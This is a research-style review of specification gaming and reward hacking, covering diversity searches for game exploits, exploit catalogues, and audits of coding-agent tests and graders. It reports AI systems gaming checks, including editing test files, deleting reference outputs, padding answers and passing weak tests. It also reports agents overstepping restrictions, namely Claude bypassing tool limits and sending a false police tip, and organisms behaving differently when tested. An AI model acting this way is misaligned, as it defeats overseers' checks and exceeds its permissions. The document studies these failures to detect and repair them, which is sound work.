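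The method can also leave out an acceptable answer entirely. GX-Chen and colleagues derive a formula for how often the best policy gives each answer when some reward functions are more likely to be right than others. If three answers have reward functions with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model gives two answers per question during training, the formula assigns them probabilities of 67%, 33% and zero. With four answers per question, the third answer's probability rises to about 11%. Someone who sampled the model trained with two answers per question to find out which answers the objective accepts would never see the third one.

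## Experiments that used such a search to find exploits

Most of the searches described so far were for useful variety, such as several gaits for one robot. A few teams have instead searched for many weaknesses at once, mostly in games, where developers want to find unfair tricks before players do.

### Mapping the easy goals in a football game

*Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis by Machine Learning* (Southey, Xiao and colleagues, 2005) describes an early attempt, involving Electronic Arts, to find "sweet spots" in the company's football game FIFA'99, meaning moves that score with unreasonable ease. In one scenario, the player takes a corner kick and chooses where the ball should land. In another, a lone shooter faces the goalkeeper, and six numbers give the positions of the shooter, the goalkeeper and the target, two for each.

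The program tried random situations in the game and learned rules from the results. A rule might be that a shot succeeds more than 70% of the time from within five metres of the goalkeeper and at a certain angle. The program used these rules to choose which situations to try next, and continued until the rules stopped changing or time ran out. It then merged overlapping rules into regions for a designer to inspect.

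The sampling produces a map of where scoring is too easy, instead of a list of separate tricks. It could be coarse, because a sweet spot too small for a person to hit repeatedly does no harm. The method suits scenarios with a single decision, but an attack in a modern hockey game involves a long series of decisions. There are far too many combinations to sample evenly, so searching them requires an agent that can learn.

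### Ten ways to beat a goalie

Fuchs and colleagues trained an agent in NHL 26 to control a forward and score against the computer-controlled goalie, starting near the centre line with nobody else on the ice. The agent used the inputs of an ordinary game controller. It could act only on every fifth frame, and the team smoothed its stick movements, so that a person could repeat whatever it learned. It earned a reward for each goal and smaller ones for moving the puck towards the net and taking promising shots.

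Each agent trained until it scored 90% of the time or stopped improving. The team then let it score 100 goals and added its average shot position and most common type of shot to a list of known strategies. The list excluded agents that scored less than 10% of the time. Later agents received no reward for a goal if a listed strategy used the same type of shot from within two metres of that position.

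The list stays fixed while an agent trains, so the agent's target doesn't change. DOMiNO trains its policies together, so each policy's diversity reward changes as the others do. Fuchs and colleagues also wanted a rule that game testers could adjust themselves, and a distance in metres is easier to understand than a fraction of the best achievable reward.

Of the 20 agents the team trained in the ordinary way, nine learned a snapshot from the left side of the goal and 11 learned a backhand shot from the right. Two ten-round diversity-seeking searches found both strategies and eight more. Computing time doesn't explain the difference, because an ordinary agent took between 16 and 152 minutes to train, and one ten-round search took 14 hours, or 84 minutes per agent.

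The six strategies that matched testers' exploits came from the team's first use of the method, on an outdated version of the game that still contained those exploits. This let the developers check the output against known problems. Fuchs and colleagues don't report how many exploits the testers had found in total, so we know that the search can find real exploits, but not what share of them it finds.

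### What the hockey search missed

The team continued one of the searches to 30 rounds, which took 48 hours. Each of the first ten rounds produced a strategy above the 10% mark, as did six of the next nine and three of the last eleven. The decline suggests that strategies were running out, but an agent can also fail because it got stuck, so the team left failed strategies off the list to let later agents find better versions of them.

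Each of the two searches also found a strategy in its eighth round that the other never found. So if a developer changes the goalie to remove an exploit and a repeated search doesn't find it, the change may have worked, or the search may have missed the exploit. Running the old agent again doesn't show which, because even a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make that agent fail, so a tester still has to try the exploit by hand.

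Other gaps arose because the team described each strategy by its average shooting position. One agent chose between two shooting positions depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than two metres from its average position, outside the excluded circle, so later agents could still earn rewards for copying them. Fuchs and colleagues point out that a more extreme strategy could avoid exclusion entirely. If an agent divided its shots equally between two spots five metres apart, its average position would be 2.5 metres from each, and both spots would be outside the circle.

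Some agents scored without taking a shot, which the team hadn't foreseen. The software recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it didn't stop later agents from scoring the same way. The team fixed this by recording the puck's last position before the goal.

People must still decide which strategies are exploits. But if they already know a strategy is legitimate, they can put it on the list before the search starts, and the agents will look for something else.

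### What a 10% pass mark does to the count

A scoring rate of 10% is a loose threshold for "high-scoring". If the best strategy scored 90% of the time, which is the rate at which training stopped, the threshold was only a ninth of the best score. Zahavy and colleagues set theirs between a half and nine tenths of the best score in their experiments with DOMiNO.

The 30-round search therefore found 19 ways to score at least one time in ten, but they may not all be nearly optimal. With a pass mark of 80%, the count could be much lower. The 20 ordinary agents may have settled on two patterns because those two scored best. If so, part of the gap between two and ten comes from the loose tolerance, not from any weakness of retraining.

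This is less of a problem for finding exploits, because a developer may well want to know about an easy trick that works 40% of the time. To use the count as a measure of underspecification, though, readers need each strategy's scoring rate so that they can apply a stricter threshold. The count also depends on the two-metre rule. Fuchs and colleagues expect that they would have found fewer strategies if they had ignored the type of shot.

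### Repeated seeds in other games

There is stronger evidence that retraining misses strategies in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022). The method also trains policies one after another, but it needs no description of behaviour such as a shot type. Instead, it calculates how likely each earlier policy would have been to take the same actions:

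**novelty of a run = − Σ log (probability that the earlier policy takes the same action)**

The novelty of ten actions is about 1.05 if an earlier policy gives each of them a probability of 90%, and about 23 if it gives each of them 10%. A run whose novelty is below a set threshold earns no reward from the game, only a bonus for being different.

In one test, an agent starts in the middle of four landmarks and earns a reward for reaching any of them, so there are four known solutions. The method found all four within four rounds at each of three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the landmark with the highest reward was an eighth of the size of the largest one, and none of the competing methods learned to reach it. Most diversity searches lack this kind of check against a known set of solutions, although four is a small number.

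The other games had more complicated strategies. In Monster-Hunt, two agents can each eat apples for 2 points or catch a monster together for 5 points each, but an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2 points. The StarCraft tests used two battle maps. In the table, both methods trained the same number of policies.

| Game | Policies trained | Strategies from ordinary restarts | Strategies from the novelty search |
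|---|---|---|---|
| Monster-Hunt | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| StarCraft, easier map | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| StarCraft, harder map | 4 | 2 | 4 |

In Monster-Hunt, every ordinary restart learned to eat apples. The novelty search also found agents that waited for the monster together in a corner or along an edge, and agents that chased it together, which is the best strategy. So restarts can miss the best policies as well as the range of high-scoring ones, and a pass mark based on the restarts' best score would be too low.

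These counts have their own weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues judged the StarCraft strategies by eye, and neither method could find more than four strategies with four policies. The method also sets no minimum score. It looks for strategies that small changes can't improve, and some of these score well below the best.

### Searching for situations instead of policies

A search can also keep one trained policy fixed and look for situations in which it fails. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* with TiZero, an AI trained for 45 days to play a simulated football game. They divided the pitch into 160 cells and sorted situations by which cell the ball was in. For each cell and each of 51 other policies, they looked for arrangements of players in which the other policy would do better than TiZero. The other policies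 were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that came with the game. The archive of results had 8,160 places to fill, one for each combination of cell and policy.

In about 90% of the situations the search found, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero. On random arrangements, TiZero was slightly better on average. In the worst cases, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and took shots from narrow angles. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent could walk past three defenders and score.

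The number of filled cells doesn't measure how many weaknesses TiZero has, because the same mistake can occur all over the pitch. Some of the scores may also be too high, because the game involves chance and the archive kept whichever situation looked worst for TiZero after only four repetitions, which favours lucky results.

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compared MAP-Elites, a search of this kind, with random testing. Each method ran 5,000 tests on each of three simulated tasks, and the whole experiment was repeated ten times. In a spacecraft-landing task, MAP-Elites found 189% more kinds of faulty behaviour than random testing. Each kind was a cell in a grid that recorded where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling.

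When Mazouni and colleagues instead compared how the failed landings ended, the failures from the diversity searches were up to 30% less varied than those from random testing. They suggest that the craft touched down in many different ways but then kept hitting the same edge of the landscape. An engineer might reasonably call that one fault. On the other two tasks, a walking robot and a taxi, the searches did not find significantly more kinds of faulty behaviour. MAP-Elites did find 30% more failures with the robot, so counting failures alone would have made the search look more informative than it was.

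### Gaming the measure of diversity

A diversity-seeking search gives the agent a second objective: to differ from what the search has already found. This objective, like any other, can reward behaviour that its author didn't want. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives a mild example and a more serious one.

In the mild example, they trained a language model to recommend cities to visit. With no reward for variety, it recommended Tokyo 97 times out of 100. When they rewarded the average distance between pairs of responses, two cities, New Orleans and Asheville, made up 85 of the 100 recommendations. Average distance can be higher when responses cluster at two extremes than when they are spread evenly. For four responses on a line from 0 to 1, even spacing gives an average distance of 0.56, while putting two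 at each end gives 0.67.

Chen and colleagues therefore preferred a measure based on a determinant, which is large only if the responses all differ from one another. In their version, four completely unrelated responses score 16 before the final logarithm, while two unrelated pairs of duplicates score 9. The model then recommended 11 cities.

The better formula didn't prevent the serious case, in which a model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. The model was trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded for correct final answers and for variety. After correctly working out that a girl had 110 coins, for instance, it went on to an unrelated puzzle about powers of 5. The added text made the responses differ from one another, and the answer checker ignored it.

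The team's first repair reduced the diversity reward for responses that had little to do with the question. The model then added text that was only superficially related. For example, after correctly answering a question about Bobby's lunch breaks, it made up a problem about Bobby's dog. Replacing the answer checker with a reward model that judged the whole response stopped the behaviour. The resulting model got 76.3% of problems right on the first attempt, compared with 76.8% for a model trained without the diversity reward. With ten attempts per problem, it solved 91.2%, compared with 87.9% for the other model. But a reward model is also an underspecified objective, so this repair moves the problem to a grader that may be harder to exploit.

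The irrelevant text partly shows what the objective leaves open, because the answer checker accepts responses that contain it. But it would inflate a count of the different ways to solve the problem, since one solution followed by a hundred different digressions would be counted as a hundred behaviours.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. When they gave a bonus for variety in all responses, or only in wrong ones, the responses became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty kept responses shorter but didn't restore accuracy. Capping the bonus, reducing it gradually during training and giving it only for correct answers worked better.

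They also offer a proof that the bonus can't change which policies are best, but the bonus can change which response scores highest. The proof uses the potential shaping argument, in which the additions cancel along the way. The diversity of the finished response doesn't cancel, and it varies from one response to another.

Rewarding only correct answers wouldn't by itself have stopped Chen and colleagues' model from exploiting its reward, because its answers were correct. One of Hu and colleagues' measures is the share of a response's formulas that appear in none of the other responses. A correct solution whose four formulas all appear in other responses scores zero. Adding an unrelated problem with four new formulas would raise its score to 50%.

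## Published catalogues of specification gaming

Researchers have compiled public lists of exploits that people found by accident. These cases suggest when a deliberate search would have helped and when ordinary training was enough.

### Two early collections

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published the best-known list in April 2018 as a spreadsheet with 30 examples. Krakovna combined several earlier lists and added a form for anyone to submit cases. Krakovna decides which submissions qualify, and a behaviour must clearly be a hack, not just a poor or surprising solution.

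Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples in April 2020, which appears to be the latest official count. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy of the spreadsheet, includes work from 2021 and has 74 lines. Some of those lines are headings or overflow from long entries, so the list had grown by about a dozen examples at most when the copy was made.

The other large collection covers digital evolution, in which a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the ones that score best. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 they received. The people who submitted the chosen anecdotes became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. Only two of the paper's four categories consist mainly of exploits. One covers scores that didn't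 match the researcher's aim, and the other covers bugs in simulators and hardware. The remaining two cover parallels with biology and legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations.

The two collections overlap, so adding their totals would count many cases twice. The copied spreadsheet credits Lehman and colleagues for at least 12 entries, three of which come from one project, Karl Sims's simulated creatures of 1994.

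### Catalogues of language-model agents

Newer catalogues record whole runs instead of anecdotes. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 command-line tasks in which an agent can pass the automatic check without doing the job as intended. The dataset has 3,632 runs that use an exploit and 2,352 honest ones, from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The exploits are specific to each task, so fixing the software that runs the tests would not remove them all.

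*RH-Detect* (2026) merges eleven datasets and sorts specification gaming into five types: gaming the style of an answer, agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, passing a check without a genuine solution, altering the check itself, and concealment. In one example of altering the check, a model working on a number puzzle could edit the test file and replaced the checking function with one that always passes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts exploits by what they act on. Its four levels run from surface features, such as length or politeness, to the tools, tests and cameras around the agent.

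Some recent cases involve written instructions and no score. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its model Claude acting on real websites in unintended ways. For example, Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

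In another case, Anthropic's instructions had a gap. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or making destructive submissions. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Claude sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a police form. Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. The rules were still underspecified, since both leaving the form alone and filling it in arguably complied with them.

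Whether a case like the police form belongs in a catalogue depends on the definition used. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) applies the term "reward hacking" only to exploits that target a reward or a measurement, which would exclude that case.

### Ten cases

In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted an agent to finish the race quickly. They also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the extra reward had changed the optimal policy, so the circling wasn't a failure of training.

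A team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari game Q\*bert to maximize the game's own score. Players are supposed to complete one level after another. One player found a sequence of moves that kept the game on the first level, with the platforms blinking, while its score rose rapidly. It scored nearly a million points, when the previous best was around 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

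In a study by Peter Krcah, biologically inspired creatures were supposed to jump. Krcah first scored each one by the greatest height of its centre of gravity, and some grew into tall towers instead of jumping. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high as before. Watching them showed that they had grown a long pole with a heavy top and were tipping over, so that the foot of the pole swung into the air.

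Robert Feldt wanted software that would brake an aircraft quickly but gently as it landed on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. The software was applying forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, produced two of the cases. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested it on a broken sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the researchers scored each program by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in text files. One evolved program deleted those files, and every program in its population then received a perfect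 score. The researchers noticed the sudden increase in perfect scores, read the programs and found that they were still broken.

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers always alternated the two. The best networks ignored the objects and reversed the previous outcome, eating every second item. The researchers discovered this because the networks had almost no connections.

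A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its attempts through a camera, and their judgements trained the reward model. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

In the ninth case, Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a diversity-seeking search that keeps the best policy in each cell of a grid, to find ways for a robot to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They had disabled the robot's gripper and expected only clumsy pushing. The search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper open, which let the robot carry the box around.

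In the most recent case, relayed by Willison (2026), a team asked a coding agent, GPT-6 Astra, to apply the fixes from a security review. Everything stopped working because the model had secured the insecure features by switching them off. It had also marked them to be switched back on after the fixes, so this may have been an unwelcome first step rather than a cheat.

### Which exploits won and which tied

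The catalogues don't compare each exploit's score with that of the intended behaviour, so the classification below is our own. "Ordinary training" includes any search that optimises only the score, such as evolutionary search.

| Case | Score against the intended behaviour | Would an obvious behaviour distance separate them? | Did ordinary training find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat going in circles | Higher | Yes, by the route | Yes |
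| Q\*bert bug | Much higher | Yes, by levels completed | Yes |
| Tipping poles | Much higher | Yes, by the movement | Yes |
| Aircraft overflow | Higher | Yes, by the force applied | Yes |
| Empty list | Tied | Yes, by the output | Yes |
| Deleted files | Tied | Yes, by the output or the files changed | Yes |
| Alternate eating | Tied or close | No, unless the order changes | Yes |
| Hovering hand | Tied, if it fools the judge | Only by the object's position | Yes |
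| Forced gripper | Higher | Yes, by where the box ends up | Unknown |
| Disabled features | Tied on security alone | Yes, by which features work | Yes, in normal use |

When an exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour, plain optimisation tends towards it, and an unusually high score often reveals the exploit. A tenfold improvement in jumping and a game score forty times the record are both good reasons to watch what the agent is doing. A developer can look for such exploits fairly easily by optimising hard and investigating any result that seems too good.

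There is no such warning when an exploit ties with the intended solution. A correct sorting program would have passed the same tests as the one that returned an empty list. If GenProg had produced the correct program first, the researchers would have had no reason to suspect that an empty list would pass too. A diversity-seeking search would have kept going, and comparing outputs would have immediately separated the two programs. Such a search probably helps most with exploits that tie and with exploits that are hard to reach, such as a blow that has to hit a box at just the right angle.

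Ordinary training still found the tied exploits in the table, probably because they were easy to find. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. They also describe a harmless case in which Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots to drive towards a light. The two expected a classic design that steers with slight turns, but many of the robots reached the light by spinning. A huge part of the space of possible controllers produces spinning, and only a tiny part produces the classic design, so a search that starts at random is more likely to end at spinning.

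Two of the cases would distort a diversity search. If the search compared behaviour using images from the judge's camera, the hovering hand and a real grasp would look alike, so the distance measure would miss the difference, as the reward does. Once the files are deleted, every program gets full marks, so the search would instead record a vast range of broken programs as high-scoring. Restoring the grader to its original state before each test would prevent this.

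Patching exploits one by one is a crude diversity search. After Krcah blocked the towers, the search produced the poles. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the program then found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The hockey search automated much the same process by withholding the reward for strategies it had already found.

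### When the reward was right

An agent trained on a reward with no loophole can also go wrong if its skills carry over to a new situation but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation.

In their main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it learns to earn reward by following an expert agent that always visits them correctly. After training, the researchers replace the expert with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still follows it, even though it can observe that its reward is now negative.

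The goals "follow the red agent" and "visit the spheres in order" produce the same movements and earn the same reward in training. A search confined to the training environment would therefore record only one behaviour, however good its distance measure. An auditor has to change the environment to tell the two goals apart. The reward was correct, so repairing it wouldn't help. The developer needs training situations in which the two goals lead to different actions.

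Language models can do this without further training. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions, each with two unknown quantities that it had to ask about. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

The networks that ate every second item are a borderline case. Their score rewarded what the researchers wanted, but the flaw was in the order in which the items were presented. Krakovna and colleagues treat the training environment as part of the specification, which makes this specification gaming. Someone who counts only the score could equally call it goal misgeneralisation. The researchers fixed the problem by shuffling the items, without changing how the networks were scored.

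### What case reports leave out

A catalogue can't include an exploit that nobody noticed, and even a careful search of the records can miss one. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

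Some exploits also disappear when someone tests for them. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating in response. Ofria found out only because replication rates in the main population began to rise again.

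The catalogues don't record how many objectives caused no trouble, so they can't provide a rate of specification gaming. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often such surprises occur. The newer datasets have exact counts, and exploits make up 61% of the combined exploit and honest runs in Terminal Wrench. That figure doesn't measure how often agents cheat, because Bercovich and colleagues included only tasks that agents could exploit, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that the exploit runs came from agents whose prompts contained extra text to elicit hacking.

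Striking cases are also more likely to reach a list. Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection. According to a comment on the forum post *specification gaming examples in ai*, recent attention had brought Krakovna's list a number of new submissions, so its growth partly reflects publicity. Many duller exploits never get written up. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix the problem and publish only the final, successful experiment. The lists may therefore greatly understate how many exploits people have seen and make the typical one look stranger than it is.

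### Hiding known exploits to test a search

A catalogue could still be useful as a test set. Researchers could take tasks with documented exploits, leave the exploits in place, and run a search without telling its designers what the exploits are. The share of known exploits that the search recovers would be a rough measure of its power. They should also run ordinary training with the same computing budget, since otherwise a good result might show only that the exploits were easy to find.

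Suppose a test set has 20 exploits, of which 12 earn more reward than the intended behaviour and eight earn the same. Ordinary training recovers 11 of the 12 and two of the eight, while a diversity search recovers 11 and six. Overall recovery rises from 65% to 85%, but recovery of the equal-reward exploits rises from 25% to 75%, so reporting only the overall figure would hide most of what the diversity search contributed.

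Famous cases such as the boat race would make poor test material for a language-model attacker, because its training data may describe them. Planting new exploits avoids this problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two kinds of exploit, a hidden solution and tests that the agent can read, in a suite of 89 command-line tasks. It is designed to measure how reliably agents resist cheating, but researchers could use the same set-up to test a search. The benchmark detects only the planted exploits, so someone would have to review anything else the search found.

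Recovery rates measured on real cases will probably be too optimistic, because ordinary training already found most documented exploits. Researchers can make planted exploits harder to find, for instance by having them require a long sequence of actions and earn no more reward than a legitimate solution. The test should also record how many policies a person had to inspect. A search that flags every unusual policy might recover all 20 exploits and still be useless if it also flags 10,000 harmless policies.

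## Audits of the tests that reward coding agents

Developers often train a coding agent by giving it a programming task, running tests on the program it writes, and rewarding it if the program passes. This setting offers the most direct way to measure how underspecified a real objective is. The test suite is the objective, and every passing program is in the high-scoring set, so nobody has to choose a tolerance. Most tasks also come with a reference solution, so an auditor can run it and another passing program and see where they differ.

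Only some of those differences matter. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three nested sets of behaviour. The smallest contains what the tests check. The middle one contains everything the task description requires. The largest contains everything the reference solution does, including incidental choices such as the wording of an error message.

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts names, ignoring case, but the tests use only lower-case names. A program that puts "Zoe" before "adam" would pass the tests despite being wrong. So would a correct program whose error message differs from the reference solution's. Both programs differ from the reference solution, so an audit has to find the differences and then decide which ones break a requirement.

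### Forty-nine tasks and two attackers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks built from real problems in open-source Python projects. Rajan took the first 50 and dropped one because its reference solution failed in the test set-up. The remaining 49 all come from two projects, Astropy and Django. For each task, Rajan gave the attacker the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. The attacker had to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem.

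Passing the tests doesn't show that a patch is wrong, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference in two stages:

1. Compare the text, ignoring spacing and comments. A patch that matches is simply the correct fix.
2. For the rest, have a language model write a script that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the ones the issue mentions. Run the script twice on the reference, discard any input whose result varies, and then run it on the patch.

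A task counts as hackable if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the reference on at least one input.

The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Rajan counted all 14 as hackable, a rate of 28.6%. But on three of them, the only passing patches were the correct fix, so the revised rate is 22.4%. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same instructions, 57.8% of the tasks were hackable. The table gives percentages of all 49 tasks, averaged over three runs for Sonnet 5.5.

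| Attacker | Passed the tests | Differed from the reference on any input | Differed on an input the issue mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stronger attacker found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each of its three runs but 35 different ones across all three, so even a strong attacker misses some in a single run.

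The bottom row shows that some passing patches were correct fixes, even though the attacker was told to cheat. An audit that didn't compare patches with the reference and counted every pass would have reported these as exploits. Sonnet 5.5 wrote the correct fix in 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) when it couldn't see the reference, and in 6 of 141 (4%) when it could. Many of these bugs need only a small change, so the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The attacker sometimes labelled its patch as the true fix. It may also have remembered some of the fixes, since the benchmark is public.

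Showing the attacker part of the reference reduces this problem, but an agent in training never sees the reference. The 57.8% figure therefore applies to a well-informed attacker, and 32.0% is closer to what an agent could find from the issue and the tests.

Some of the patches behind these rates are plainly cheats, such as one that returned the exact text the test expected, whatever the input. Others are closer to incomplete work. One task was based on an issue about version numbers ending in "dev", and a passing patch fixed those but still failed on numbers ending in "rc1", which the reference handles. When Rajan counted only the patches that a human reader considered cheats, the rate for Sonnet 4 fell from 22.4% to 16.3%. Nobody reviewed the stronger attacker's patches this way.

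Rajan also checked whether AI systems in general do better on hackable tasks, using the published results of 134 submissions to the benchmark. The submissions passed the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap comes from some tasks being easier to pass, rather than from weak tests inflating scores. All 28 were among the 32 tasks on which the attacker could pass the tests at all, and comparing those 32 with the other tasks gave almost the same gap. Weak tests had a modest extra effect, which appeared only after Rajan combined the three runs.

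### Which differences are wrong

The 873 patches from Rajan's audit of training data, described earlier, show what agents actually submit, rather than what an attacker could get past the tests. Most of them behaved differently from the reference on some input, but only 169 (19.4%) did so on a case the issue describes. The language model reviewer classified 60 of these 169 as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear.

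The wrong fixes are 6.9% of the patches. A second model agreed on 56 of them and marked 32 others as wrong, so the rate is 6.4% counting only patches that both models marked as wrong, and 10.5% counting patches that either did. No human labelled these cases. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did, so a difference between the two can also reveal a fault in the reference.

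Rajan repeated the audit on patches from other sources.

| Source of the passing patches | Patches run | Different on a stated case | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Leaderboard of the DeepSWE benchmark | 1,344 | 40.3% | 0.9% |

PatchDiff, which Wang, Pradel and Liu introduced in 2025, also runs AI-written patches alongside the reference, and people then review the differences. According to Yao and colleagues, reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches as incorrect and couldn't tell whether most of the others were correct.

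TestJack, the method Yao and colleagues built, tries to settle this with tests based on the task description:

1. A language model splits the description into separate requirements and examines a passing program for any that it may break.
2. It writes a test for each suspected fault. The test must pass on the reference and fail on the program.
3. A second model checks whether the description really requires what the test demands, without relying on the reference.

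TestJack rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing programs from five benchmarks. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's developers had written its tests from scratch to avoid weak ones. Some of the rejected programs cheated, while others merely failed to handle a case. One that cheated was supposed to make a compressed file smaller and did so by cutting off the end, which left a file that nobody could open.

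The results for DeepSWE are hard to reconcile. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing programs, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9% as wrong. They examined different models and runs, but Rajan had found that 40.3% of the patches differed from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to the TestJack figure, so much of the disagreement may be about which differences count as wrong. Rajan required two models to call a patch wrong and a third, stricter review to confirm it, and describes the result as a lower bound. People would need to read a sample of the disputed programs to tell which figure is more accurate.

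Yao and colleagues also show why an audit should examine actual solutions instead of only reading the tests. On three of the benchmarks, they tried SWE-ABS, an existing method that strengthens each test suite before anyone has submitted a program. It caught only 9.9% of the programs that the full TestJack audit rejected. Many gaps in a test suite become apparent only when somebody has a wrong program that passes it, which supports searching for different high-scoring solutions.

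### Several exploits in one task, and repeated repair

Command-line tasks give an agent more ways to cheat, because it can often change the machine on which the tests run. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited 1,860 such tasks from five benchmarks. They told three leading models to pass each task's automatic check without doing the work, but didn't let them see the check's code. A language model then reviewed the passing runs and classed 3,632 of them as exploits. It classed the remaining quarter as honest solutions, despite the instruction to cheat. The exploits covered 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. People checked the first 49 of these tasks and found no false alarms.

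Some tasks had several unrelated exploits. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Different runs passed by faking the installed software, the running display or the program that reports the sizes. Blocking one of these exploits would leave the other two, so the share of hackable tasks understates how many exploits there are.

Zeng and colleagues then tried to repair the graders automatically. They first moved each grader to a separate sandbox that the agent couldn't reach, copying over only the agent's output. Next, one model looked for an exploit and another repaired the grader, for up to 15 rounds. Each repaired grader had to still accept known honest solutions, and a fresh agent had to be able to solve the task honestly. The exploit search and the repair both used a weaker model than those that later tested the repaired graders.

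The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models, succeeded on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a widely used benchmark.

| State of the grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without seeing the grader | Attacks using published tricks | Attacks that can read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
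| After the repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The repairs eliminated most of the successful attacks by attackers that couldn't read the grader, but an attacker that could read it still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts and beat 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. For most tasks, then, the set of high-scoring policies still contained an exploit, and the repairs had mainly made exploits harder to find. On two other collections of tasks, Opus 5 succeeded in 74.2% and 81.1% of attempts when it could read the repaired graders.

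The success rate of attacks that could read the grader fell with more rounds, from 96.1% to 76.8% after two, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% at the end. It was still falling slowly, so these results don't show how many exploits remained or whether further rounds would remove them all.

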